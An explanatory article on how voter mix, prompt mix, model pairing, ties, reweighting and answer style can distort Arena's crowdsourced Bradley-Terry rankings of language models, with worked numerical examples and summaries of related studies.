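# How voters, prompts and pairing distort crowdsourced rankings of language models

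## How votes become a ranking, and where distortion can enter

Arena is a website that ranks AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the one they prefer. Arena computes a score for every model from millions of these votes and lists the models in order. The makers of an ordinary benchmark write a fixed set of questions, usually with an answer key, and test every model on them. On Arena, visitors write the questions and judge the answers. They keep adding new questions, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. But the ranking then depends on who votes, what they ask, which models are paired and how the answers look, as well as on the models.

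Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. Two postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, founded the company behind it with the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, and it incorporated in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The company sells evaluations to AI developers and other firms, and by June 2026 those sales ran at $100 million a year. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform, which also covers images, video and code. The text chat leaderboard draws on far fewer votes, with 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on 22 November (Arena, 2026).

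The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite these ranks when they launch a model. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. An error in the ranking can therefore mislead buyers and influence what developers build next.

### From prompt to vote

A comparison on Arena, called a battle, begins when a user enters their own prompt. Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user can vote at once or keep chatting with the same pair until they have a preference. They can vote for either model, "tie" or "both are bad", according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method. After the vote, the names appear, and Arena draws new models for the next prompt even if the user stays in the same chat (*How to Compare AI Models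 in Battle Mode*, Arena, 2026). Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Votes from a separate mode, in which users choose the two models, do not count.

Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. It removes conversations in which a user spoils the anonymity by asking a model its name, which account for less than 4% of votes, and surplus copies of the most frequent prompts, which account for about 10%. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives both figures for July 2025 and lists another filter, added that September, for users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary. These precautions are sensible, but they also involve choices about whose votes and which prompts should count.

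### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Two models with equal scores are equally likely to win a vote between them. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any model's chance of winning, so only the differences between scores matter.

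The published figures use the Elo scale, also used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The lead in points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A model that wins 55% of its battles against another has odds of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. The logarithm of that is about 0.087, so the model's lead is about 35 points.

Scores at the top of the text leaderboard are close enough that small influences can change the order. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, seven points ahead of second place and 26 ahead of tenth. Under the rating formula, it should win 51 out of 100 battles against the runner-up and 54 out of 100 against the tenth-placed model. Raising a model's win rate from 50% to 52% would add 14 points to its score, enough to move the fifth-placed model (1507) past the second (1520) if the other scores stayed the same.

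Arena calculates the scores by fitting a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle is one row of data, with +1 in the column of one model, −1 in the column of its opponent and 0 everywhere else, and the outcome records which model won. The fit finds the scores that make the votes users cast most probable. Because all models are on one scale, the scores also give predictions for pairs that have never been compared. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, the predicted rate at which A beats C is about 60%. That prediction may be wrong, because A may have a weakness that matters against C but not against B.

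Until December 2023 the site used a running Elo rating, which changed a little after every vote and gave recent battles more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. The site then switched to fitting the whole history of votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that ran the site at the time, explains that most models stay the same once released, so the order of the battles should not matter, and that fitting all the votes together gives steadier scores.

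The formula doesn't account for ties, so they need a separate rule. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. When Arena leaves ties out of the text table, the leading models lose roughly a quarter of their votes and the scores spread apart. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash was 29 points with ties and 36 without. Tang (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found ties 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated very easy and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. A tie may therefore occur because the question was simple and both models got it right, which is poor evidence that they are equally strong. A model that happened to receive many easy prompts would collect more ties, and its score would drift towards those of its opponents.

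### Intervals and ranks

Every score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. LMArena's published ranking code includes a method for computing 95% intervals. Arena used to find the intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scores many times on random resamples of the battles. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same result with far less computing. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had a score of 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1503 ± 3 from 84,375.

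The confidence intervals don't account for bias. If the visitors who vote differ in taste from the people a reader has in mind, ten times as many votes from the same visitors would shrink an interval to about a third of its width but wouldn't move its centre.

Arena now lists two kinds of rank alongside the score. The raw rank is a model's place in the order of scores, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places compatible with all the models' intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own.

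The table for 9 to 15 November, as the Chinese technology site ITHome published it in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), provides an example. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval ran from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lay wholly above that, so its best rank was 1. Two other models' intervals ended above 1516, Gemini 4 Argon's at 1527 and Meta's Muse Wonder's at 1517, so Carbon's worst rank was 3. Muse Wonder had a raw rank of 3 and, in Arena's own table, a spread from 1 to 8.

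Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a generous rule. Claude Opus 4.7, in eighth place, had a spread from 3 to 14. Carbon's spread also included rank 3, so the two counted as tied, even though the top of Claude Opus 4.7's score interval, 1505, was eleven points below the bottom of Carbon's.

### Why a battle looks protected

Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparison because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. If Arena asked each user to grade a single answer out of ten, a model that drew lenient graders or easy prompts would come out ahead for reasons unrelated to the model itself. In a battle, both models face the same prompt and the same voter, so a strict voter or a hard prompt affects both. Hiding the models' names also keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, at least where users cannot recognise a model by its style.

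This protection covers only what shifts both answers equally. The appeal of A's answer can be modeled as a sum of three terms: A's general strength, the ease of the prompt and leniency of the voter, and how well A suits this particular prompt and voter. The vote depends on A's appeal minus B's, so the second term, which is the same for both models, cancels out. The third can differ between them, so it still affects the vote. If A writes excellent code and clumsy French, a battle over a Python bug and a battle over a French poem measure different gaps between A and B, even if each battle is fair.

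The battle itself can also favour one model over the other. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it interrupts with a battle between two random models. In those votes, Arena found a bias towards the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. It added a term to the regression to account for each effect.

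### Confounding, dependence on the mix, and style

The ranking can mislead in three ways that call for different repairs.

Confounding is a difference between two models' scores that comes from the prompts, voters or opponents they happened to get. A likely case arose in December 2023, when LMSYS, the site's organiser, separated the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found the March version at 1201 and the June version at 1152. With a 49-point lead, the March version should win 57% of battles against the June version. But the March version had left the site at the end of June, so the two had collected most of their votes at different times. LMSYS offered three explanations: the users and their prompts had changed over the summer, the March version had never faced the models that arrived later, or people really did prefer it. Because the scores alone could not show which explanation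 was right, LMSYS put the March version back, partly in direct battles against the June version. Its results held up after 1,000 new votes, which supports a real preference, though 1,000 votes is a small sample.

In principle, a leaderboard can remove confounding by comparing models under the same conditions, or by weighting the votes to approximate that. Arena does some of this through pair reweighting, which gives more weight to battles between models that are rarely matched. Critics doubt that conditions are equal in practice. The best-known critique, a 2025 audit titled *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reports undisclosed private testing and unequal access to Arena's data.

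Even if every model faced exactly the same prompts and voters, a different mix of prompts and voters could produce a different ranking. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of almost 590 points and 23 points.

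What, then, is GPT-4's lead over Llama? If half the prompts concern Python games and half concern films, GPT-4 wins 75% overall and leads by about 190 points. If only a tenth concern Python games, it wins 58% and leads by 54. Add an imaginary third model that beats Llama by a steady 100 points on everything, and GPT-4 ranks above it in the even mix and below it in the film-heavy one. Nobody has made a mistake in either ranking. More votes would not settle which is right, and neither would a fairer draw, since the two rankings answer different questions. (The samples are small and the judge was a machine, so the figures serve to show the mechanism and should not be taken as estimates of either model's strength.)

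Voters may favour an answer because it is long, or because headings, bold type and lists make it look thorough. This can happen even when the prompts and voters are identical and everyone accepts their mix. LMSYS (2024) responded with style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the regression to compare models with style held equal. This correction is debatable. A reader who finds a list easier to use has a good reason to vote for it, but that vote looks the same in the data as one from a reader who was merely impressed by the list.

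### Distorted for whom?

A ranking is distorted if it departs from some target, and people who call Arena's ranking distorted do not all have the same target in mind. Chiang and colleagues define the target as the scores that would best fit the votes if every pair of models were equally likely to meet. This definition specifies how models are paired but not which prompts or voters to use, so the target depends on whatever prompts and voters the site attracts while the votes come in.

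This is close to the right quantity for someone who wants to know which model Arena's visitors prefer. The visitors' unusualness becomes a problem when someone wants to know what the general public would prefer. Chiang and colleagues (2024) expected their users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" keen to try the latest models, and warned that this could bias the sample. They added that prompts typed into a chat website might not resemble the use of models in business products or specialised fields. That warning is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which describes the prompts as an accurate reflection of real-world applications.

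The crowd has grown a great deal since the 2024 paper, which drew on about 90,000 users. Arena now describes a community that runs from AI enthusiasts and students to developers and everyday users. Neither description gives the share of votes each group casts, which one would need to correct for the mix of voters. The prompts are easier to describe. In early 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) placed 3,086,586 text votes, a third of the total, under software and IT services. A software firm and a publisher could reasonably want different rankings, since a model's lead can vary by category. Gemini 4 Carbon led software and IT services by one point and the overall ranking by seven.

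For a reader who cares about correct answers, it also matters who judges them. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge a random sample of battles without seeing the models' names, using a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. In battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b, the original users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time, while the two graduate judges preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. This raises its Elo lead from about 250 points to between 330 and 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The 81% therefore reflects what users liked but understates GPT-4-Turbo's lead when the answers are checked.

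When the company raised its first money in 2025, Angelopoulos said in Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform* (2025) that the hard question is how well AI does its work "for specific use cases, and for whom". A single overall table gives only one answer, which can change with the mix of prompts even when the models stay the same. When Arena began to count votes from interrupted chats in May 2026, it noted that these brought longer and harder prompts, with more coding and instruction following, and told readers to expect scores to shift slightly.

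## What the fitted score averages over

Bradley-Terry scores predict a win rate for every pair of models, but real votes can depart from those predictions. The regression still returns one score per model. That score is one kind of average of the votes, and a different kind can put a different model first.

### How the fit balances its errors

Let p_ij be the share of battles that model i won against model j, s(i, j) the win rate that the fitted scores predict for that pair, and w_ij the weight of the pair in the fit. In a plain fit, the weight is the number of times the two models met. At the best fit, every model i satisfies

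Σ_j w_ij [p_ij − s(i, j)] = 0,

where the sum runs over all of i's opponents.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the logarithm of the votes' probability changes as i's score goes up. The fit maximises that probability, so the rate is zero. In a plain fit, this means each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If a model won 600 of its 1,000 battles, the fit gives it a score at which the formula predicts 600 wins against the opponents it met.

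Only the total has to match, so the fit can overstate a model's chances against one opponent as long as it understates them against others. If one score per model described the votes, every bracket would be zero, apart from chance, and the weights would not affect the order. Meeting one opponent more often than another would only make some scores more precise. When one score does not describe the votes, the weights determine which errors count most, so they can change which model ranks higher.

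With equal weights, the condition is that a model's observed win rates against its opponents have the same sum as its predicted ones. A higher score raises a model's predicted win rate against every opponent, so models with higher scores have larger sums. The scores therefore rank the models by their average win rate against the other models. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count, after an election rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it.

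Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the equivalence still holds when votes depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the fitted model. On Arena, that includes who the voter is and, in a plain fit, the prompt's topic. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives another proof for equal numbers of votes per pair, and warns that the result may fail when some pairs get more votes than others.

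A Borda count does not reflect how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and harms the poorer students a lot. Votes between chatbots have the same limitation. If 55 voters in 100 prefer A's answer for its slightly tidier layout, and 45 prefer B's because A got the facts wrong, A still wins.

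### When pairing decides the order

Suppose that A beats B in 55% of their battles and C in 60%, while B beats C in 80%. With equal weights, B comes first, about 25 points ahead of A, even though A wins both of its match-ups. B's large margin over C brings the sum of its two win rates to 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25, against 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15 for A.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted, equal weights | Fitted, A–B battles ten times as common |
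|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 46.5% | 53.8% |
| A over C | 60% | 68.5% | 71.6% |
| B over C | 80% | 71.5% | 68.4% |

With equal weights, the fit understates A's win rate against B by 8.5 percentage points and overstates it against C by the same amount, so the errors cancel, as the condition requires. The fitted scores make B the favourite in a match that it loses more often than it wins.

If battles between A and B become more common while voters' preferences stay the same, the error on that pair gets more weight and the fit reduces it. A and B tie when they have exactly twice as many battles as each of the other pairs. Above that ratio A is ahead, and at ten times as many battles it leads by about 27 points.

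Arena has paired models unevenly. Chiang and colleagues deliberately concentrated battles on models of similar strength, whose order was hardest to determine. Among twelve models whose records they published, GPT-4-Turbo met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles and Llama-2-7b in 106.

Confidence intervals don't reveal this problem. Chiang and colleagues chose a type of interval that remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, but it is an interval for the best-fitting score, which may predict a particular match-up poorly. B loses to A 55% of the time, however narrow the interval around B's 25-point lead. Arena researchers Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil similarly write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that a fit of all the votes converges to the true scores "when such a θ∗ exists", where θ∗ stands for those scores.

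### When prompts decide the order

A change in the mix of prompts can reverse a ranking even without uneven pairing. Suppose two models, A and B, meet only each other. A wins 73.1% of battles on coding prompts, a lead of 174 points, and 26.9% on chat prompts, a deficit of 174 points. If 60% of the prompts concern coding, A wins 0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 26.9% = 54.6% of all battles and leads by about 32 points. If coding falls to 40% of prompts, A wins 45.4% and trails by about 32 points.

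Between those two mixes, each percentage point of coding changes the score by about 3.2 points. Few pairs of models have such opposite strengths, so the effect will be smaller for most. For this pair, though, a shift of a little over two percentage points would offset a seven-point lead, the margin at the top of the table in late November 2026.

Confounding is a different problem, which can give identical models different scores. Suppose now that A and B are identical but never met, because Arena retired A before B arrived. Both faced a third model, D, and each beats D in 70% of coding battles and 50% of chat battles. While A was active, 80% of prompts were about coding and the rest were chat, so A won 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of its battles with D. By the time B arrived, the coding share had fallen to 40%, so B won only 58%. The fit therefore puts A about 115 points above D and B about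 56 points above D. That gap of 59 points implies that A would beat B 58% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

Comparing the models on one type of prompt at a time correctly shows that A and B are equally strong. On coding prompts alone, both stand 147 points above D, and on chat alone both are level with it. Bringing A back for direct battles with B, as LMSYS did with the March version of GPT-4, reduces A's false lead but doesn't remove it if the old votes stay in the fit. If the two split their new battles evenly and each pair has equal weight, A's lead shrinks from 59 points to about 19. The rest remains because the fit still includes A's 66% record against D from the coding-heavy period. The direct battles show that A and B are tied only when they are analyzed separately from the older votes.

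A running Elo rating would eventually have given the old votes almost no weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a running score, unlike a fit of the whole history, adapts when the distribution of battles changes, but it never converges. Arena switched to fitting the whole history because models stay the same after release, but that reason doesn't account for changes in the prompts.

### Pair reweighting and its price

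On 23 July 2025, Arena announced an improved scheme that weights battles inversely to how often they appear, because new models start with few votes and retired models can't collect any more. LMArena later listed reweighting as a feature of Arena-Rank, the open-source package that computes the leaderboards, and described it as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

Neither announcement gives a formula, but both descriptions match the one in the 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues, which divides each battle's contribution to the fit by the probability of drawing that pair. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to public Arena votes, using each pair's observed share of the battles as the probability. If a pair accounts for a share q of N battles, each of its qN battles has weight 1/q, so the pair's total weight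 is N. Every pair that has met at least once therefore has the same total weight.

Averaging over all pairs equally puts B first in the three-model example, however often A and B meet. This is useful because the order no longer depends on the site's scheduling, but equal weighting is a convention, and not the only reasonable one. Someone choosing only between A and B has no reason to care how either does against C, and would pick A.

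The convention also makes the result depend on which models are in the field. B leads only because the field includes C, which B beats. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) exploits this dependence by adding copies of well-chosen models. Arena explained in August 2025 that battles against models no longer shown in the published table, including retired ones, still affect the scores of the models that are shown. A model's record against an obsolete chatbot can therefore count as much as its record against a current rival.

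Reweighting makes scores less precise, because it gives the most weight per vote to the pairs with the fewest votes. In Chiang and colleagues' data, each battle between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-7b would count about 29 times as much as one between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. The loss of precision can be large. If a model has 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another, wins about half of each, and both opponents count equally, its average win rate is only as precise as it would be with 360 battles split evenly between them. The interval is two-thirds wider than the total of 1,000 battles would suggest. Arena reported wider intervals after the change and told readers to expect more ties, especially where models had few votes, as on the leaderboard for image understanding.

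The problem gets worse as the list grows. The 427 models on the text leaderboard in November 2026 form 90,951 possible pairs. Its 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair, which would be enough to measure each pair's win rate to within about ten percentage points if the votes were spread evenly, but they aren't. Taken literally, the formula gives a pair that met once the same total weight as a pair that met 3,000 times.

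### Does reweighting make the scores unbiased?

Arena states on its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that because of reweighting the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. This matters because Arena does adjust them. In the version of the policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. In the current version, Arena still reserves the right to make adjustments but no longer gives the example.

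The claim is sound for a narrow target. If each pair of models has one fixed win rate, and every pair has some chance of meeting, then reweighting recovers the scores that would have resulted if every pair had fought equally often, apart from sampling error. Drawing one pair ten times as often then affects only the precision of the scores.

The second condition already fails on a leaderboard that retires models. To derive intervals for the pairwise win rates, Chiang and colleagues assume that each pair's probability of being drawn stays above some fixed positive number. A model that Arena retired in 2024 cannot be paired with one released in 2026, and no weighting can make up for battles that never took place. Such gaps are common. In a public log of Arena battles up to August 2024, only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models had at least 50 votes that were not ties.

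The first condition fails when the prompt mix changes over time, and the sampling schedule can then change a score even with reweighting on. The model in the earlier example beats D in 70% of battles on coding and 50% on chat. Suppose coding makes up 80% of prompts in the weeks after the model's launch and 40% later. If Arena draws three-quarters of the model's battles with D from the launch weeks, the model wins 64% of them and scores 100 points above D. If Arena draws only a quarter from those weeks, the model wins 60% and scores 70 points above D. The 30-point difference comes entirely from the sampling schedule. Reweighting can't remove it because every battle between the two models gets the same weight, whether early or late.

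A finer correction could remove this distortion by dividing each battle by the chance of drawing that pair at the time, so that battles from weeks when the pair was rarely drawn count for more. Chiang and colleagues do this when they estimate pairwise win rates, but their formula for the scores uses a single probability for each pair. Even the finer correction cannot adjust for a model's absence when the prompts changed.

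Reweighting also doesn't change the scores in the two prompt examples. When A and B meet only each other, there is one pair, and multiplying its bracket by any weight gives the same solution. In the example of the identical models there are two pairs, A with D and B with D, and the fit can match both win rates perfectly whatever their weights, so A keeps its 59-point advantage. The word "unbiased" in the policy is defensible for the pairing of models under stable conditions, but it doesn't cover prompts and voters, as a reader could easily assume.

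### Retiring a model while the prompts change

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates what happens when a model is retired while the mix of prompts changes. The simulation has four models, A to D, and two kinds of task, and each model's chance of winning depends on the task. B beats D 90% of the time on the first task, for example, but 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles come mostly from the first task, and the next 1,000 shift gradually towards the second. All four models stay throughout one run, while D leaves halfway through the other. Both runs use the scoring code that Arena published at the time.

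Retiring D changed the position of every model. A and D ranked lower than in the run without retirement, and B and C ranked higher. B's record against D partly explains this. If each half had contained only one task, and B and D had met equally often in both, B would have won 55% of their battles. Retiring D after the first half leaves the figure at 90%, because B no longer faces D on the tasks D does well, and later losses don't offset B's early wins.

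The simulation shows that the failure is possible but gives little indication of how large it would be on Arena. A drop in win rate from 90% to 20% turns a lead of 382 points into a deficit of 241, which is an enormous change, and with only four models there are few other opponents to dilute its effect. The audit also treats the ranking from the run without retirement as the true one. That ranking is fairer because all the models faced the same sequence of tasks, but it is still an average over both periods. Someone who cares only about the newer tasks would want a third ranking, fitted to the second half alone.

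The conditions in the simulation also occur in practice. The audit counted 205 of 243 public models as no longer active, and it found long-term changes in what users ask. The simulation predates the July 2025 reweighting, but reweighting would not have corrected the outcome, because all of D's battles would still have come from the first half.

### When the comparisons fall apart

If two models have never been compared directly, their relative scores depend on a chain of common opponents. If no chain connects them, the votes contain no information about which is better. Adding 100 points to the scores of one model and every model connected to it would not change the prediction for any observed pair.

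A global ranking requires a connecting chain, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes, but the chain isn't enough. The full condition, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites from a 1957 paper by Ford, is that for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. If one group won every battle between them, raising its scores further would always improve the fit, so there would be no best-fitting scores.

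Angelopoulos and colleagues describe adding a penalty on large scores, partly to guarantee a single solution when the votes alone don't determine one. A small penalty on the squares of the scores would give both disconnected groups the same average score. The resulting table would look complete, but the assumption that the two groups are equally strong on average would come from the penalty rather than the votes.

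The audit also simulated sparse comparison records, using seven models with true ratings from 1450 down to 1000. The ranking fitted from 2,000 battles matched the true order when any two models could be paired, but it put the bottom four in the wrong order when each model could be paired with only some of the others. According to the audit, retiring many models could eventually split Arena's record in this way, but the audit doesn't show that this has happened.

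Even without a complete break, a ranking can be fragile. If models are connected by a chain, and each link is 1,000 battles between evenly matched models, the 95% interval is about ±21 points for one link and ±43 for four. Arena's models usually have many common opponents, which keeps the error well below that. Connection does not prevent confounding either, since the two identical models with a 59-point gap are connected through D.

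### Near-copies and the product rule

Every chain relies on the product rule, under which A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests the rule on models that are near-copies of each other, where older theories of choice predict that it will fail.

The idea goes back to an objection the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so a listener who hears both can tell fairly reliably which is better. The choice between either recording and a quite different piece is largely a matter of taste. The better recording may therefore beat the other more often than their results against other music would suggest. AI companies often release near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or larger and smaller models of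 one generation.

Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. From public names and documentation, they labelled each pair as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They fixed these labels before looking at any votes. Then they let each type of pair have its own multiplier k on the score difference:

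log-odds of i beating j = k × (score of i − score of j).

A multiplier of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The fit excluded ties and set k to 1 for unrelated pairs, which served as the reference.

The estimates were 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same lab, and all three 95% intervals lay above 1. At 1.37, a model with a 55% chance of winning according to the scores actually has about a 57% chance, and a model with a 70% chance has about 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, while their results against common opponents implied 60.3%.

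The finding held up in several checks. Comparing direct results with results through shared opponents, which doesn't depend on the multiplier model, gave much the same pattern. So did fitting English prompts, code prompts and non-code prompts separately. Dropping each model's first four weeks made the effect for versions larger. A newer release of votes, from April to July 2025, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differ clearly from 1, but the release is too small to show that each one does.

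The treatment of ties matters more. Related models tie more often, with ties in 44% of battles between versions and 35% of battles between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The headline figures therefore cover only votes in which the user chose a winner, and the departure from Arena's calculation is about half as large as in those figures.

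The reason near-copies behave this way is less certain. One explanation lies in the individual vote, as in Debreu's example, and another in the averaging over prompts. If A leads B by 174 points on every prompt, it wins 73% of the time. If A instead leads by 347 points on half the prompts and is level on the rest, its average lead is the same, but it wins only 69% of the time, because win rates flatten out as leads grow. Versions of one model tend to be strong and weak on the same prompts, so their battles should resemble the first case, while battles between unrelated models should resemble the second.

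The evidence for this second explanation is mixed. Letting each model have a different score on each of 20 topics did not remove the effect in the newer votes, so broad topics can't account for it, though finer differences between prompts might. Bakshi and colleagues had AI judges choose between two models' answers, then added an answer from a near-copy of one model. When they pooled the prompts, the near-copy took votes mostly from the model it resembled. Within single prompts, this imbalance was about a third as large and, averaged over the four judges, too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that some of the pooled imbalance came from differences between prompts. The experiment is only indirect evidence about human votes, because it used AI judges choosing among three answers, which Arena's voters never do.

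Adding multipliers for related models has little effect on the order of the leaderboard. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no pair of siblings changed places. The effect is small because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. More flexible statistical models, which can represent almost any departure from the product rule, predicted new votes hardly any better than the ordinary model. This suggests that large reversals like the one in the three-model example are not common on Arena, at least when votes are averaged over all prompts and voters.

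The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. On held-out votes, the scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction with a handful of extra parameters roughly halved the error, but when Bakshi and colleagues estimated it on older votes and applied it unchanged to newer models, the gain in head-to-head predictions was too small to establish. Direct battles between the two versions are a more reliable remedy. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 such battles measured the win rate to within three percentage points, while estimates from battles against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off however many votes were added.

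## Regressions on the votes: length, formatting and tone

Style control adjusts for the effect of style on votes by giving length and formatting their own coefficients in the regression. Pair reweighting doesn't remove this effect, because a long-winded model has the same advantage in rare match-ups as in common ones.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024 to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience with them suggested. LMSYS measured each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted its headers, bold passages and lists.

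For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count).

Dividing by the sum makes the comparison proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same length, and the ratio is about 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20, but the ratio is 0.33. It can never go beyond 1 or −1, so each further doubling of an answer's length counts for less. LMSYS then normalised the ratios so that the coefficients of different features would be comparable. If z₁ to z₄ are the normalised differences and γ₁ to γ₄ their coefficients, the extended formula is

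P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))).

The fit estimates the models' scores and the four coefficients together. It can separate the effect of length from that of the model because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles with B when its answer is longer and 50% when it is shorter. The models are the same in both groups, so the fit attributes the difference to length. The leaderboard then shows only the scores a and b, which predict how the models would fare if their answers matched on all four features.

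LMSYS fitted the coefficients three times, with different features in the regression:

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, or about 43 Elo points per unit of the normalised feature. Before normalising, the feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, which is one third when one answer is twice as long as the other. LMSYS doesn't give the normalising factor in its post, but the usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If LMSYS did that, a twofold difference in length is worth at least 14 points, a third of 43, because a ratio that stays between −1 and 1 can't have a standard deviation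 above 1. If a twofold difference is about one standard deviation, which seems plausible for pairs of chatbot answers, it is worth about 43 points and turns an even contest into a 56% win rate. Even 14 points is twice the gap between first and second place in late November 2026.

The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient in the formatting-only fit includes part of the effect of length. Any style feature that LMSYS didn't measure can distort the results in the same way. Part of its effect is counted in the coefficients of the features correlated with it, and the rest stays in the models' scores.

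### Which models moved

Style control changed many ranks in August 2024, both overall and on the prompts that LMSYS classed as hard. Models could share a rank.

| Model | Overall, plain → controlled | Hard prompts, plain → controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
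| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell the most. They had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. ChatGPT-4o kept first place throughout. LMSYS described Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but it rose only one place on hard prompts and stayed sixth overall.

The correction to a model's score is roughly each coefficient multiplied by the model's average difference from its opponents on that feature. A model that uses far more or far less formatting than its opponents can therefore move a long way in the ranking even if the formatting coefficients are small. Controlling for length alone took Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone took it to eighth. GPT-4o mini fell to eighth when only length was controlled for and to 11th when only formatting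 was.

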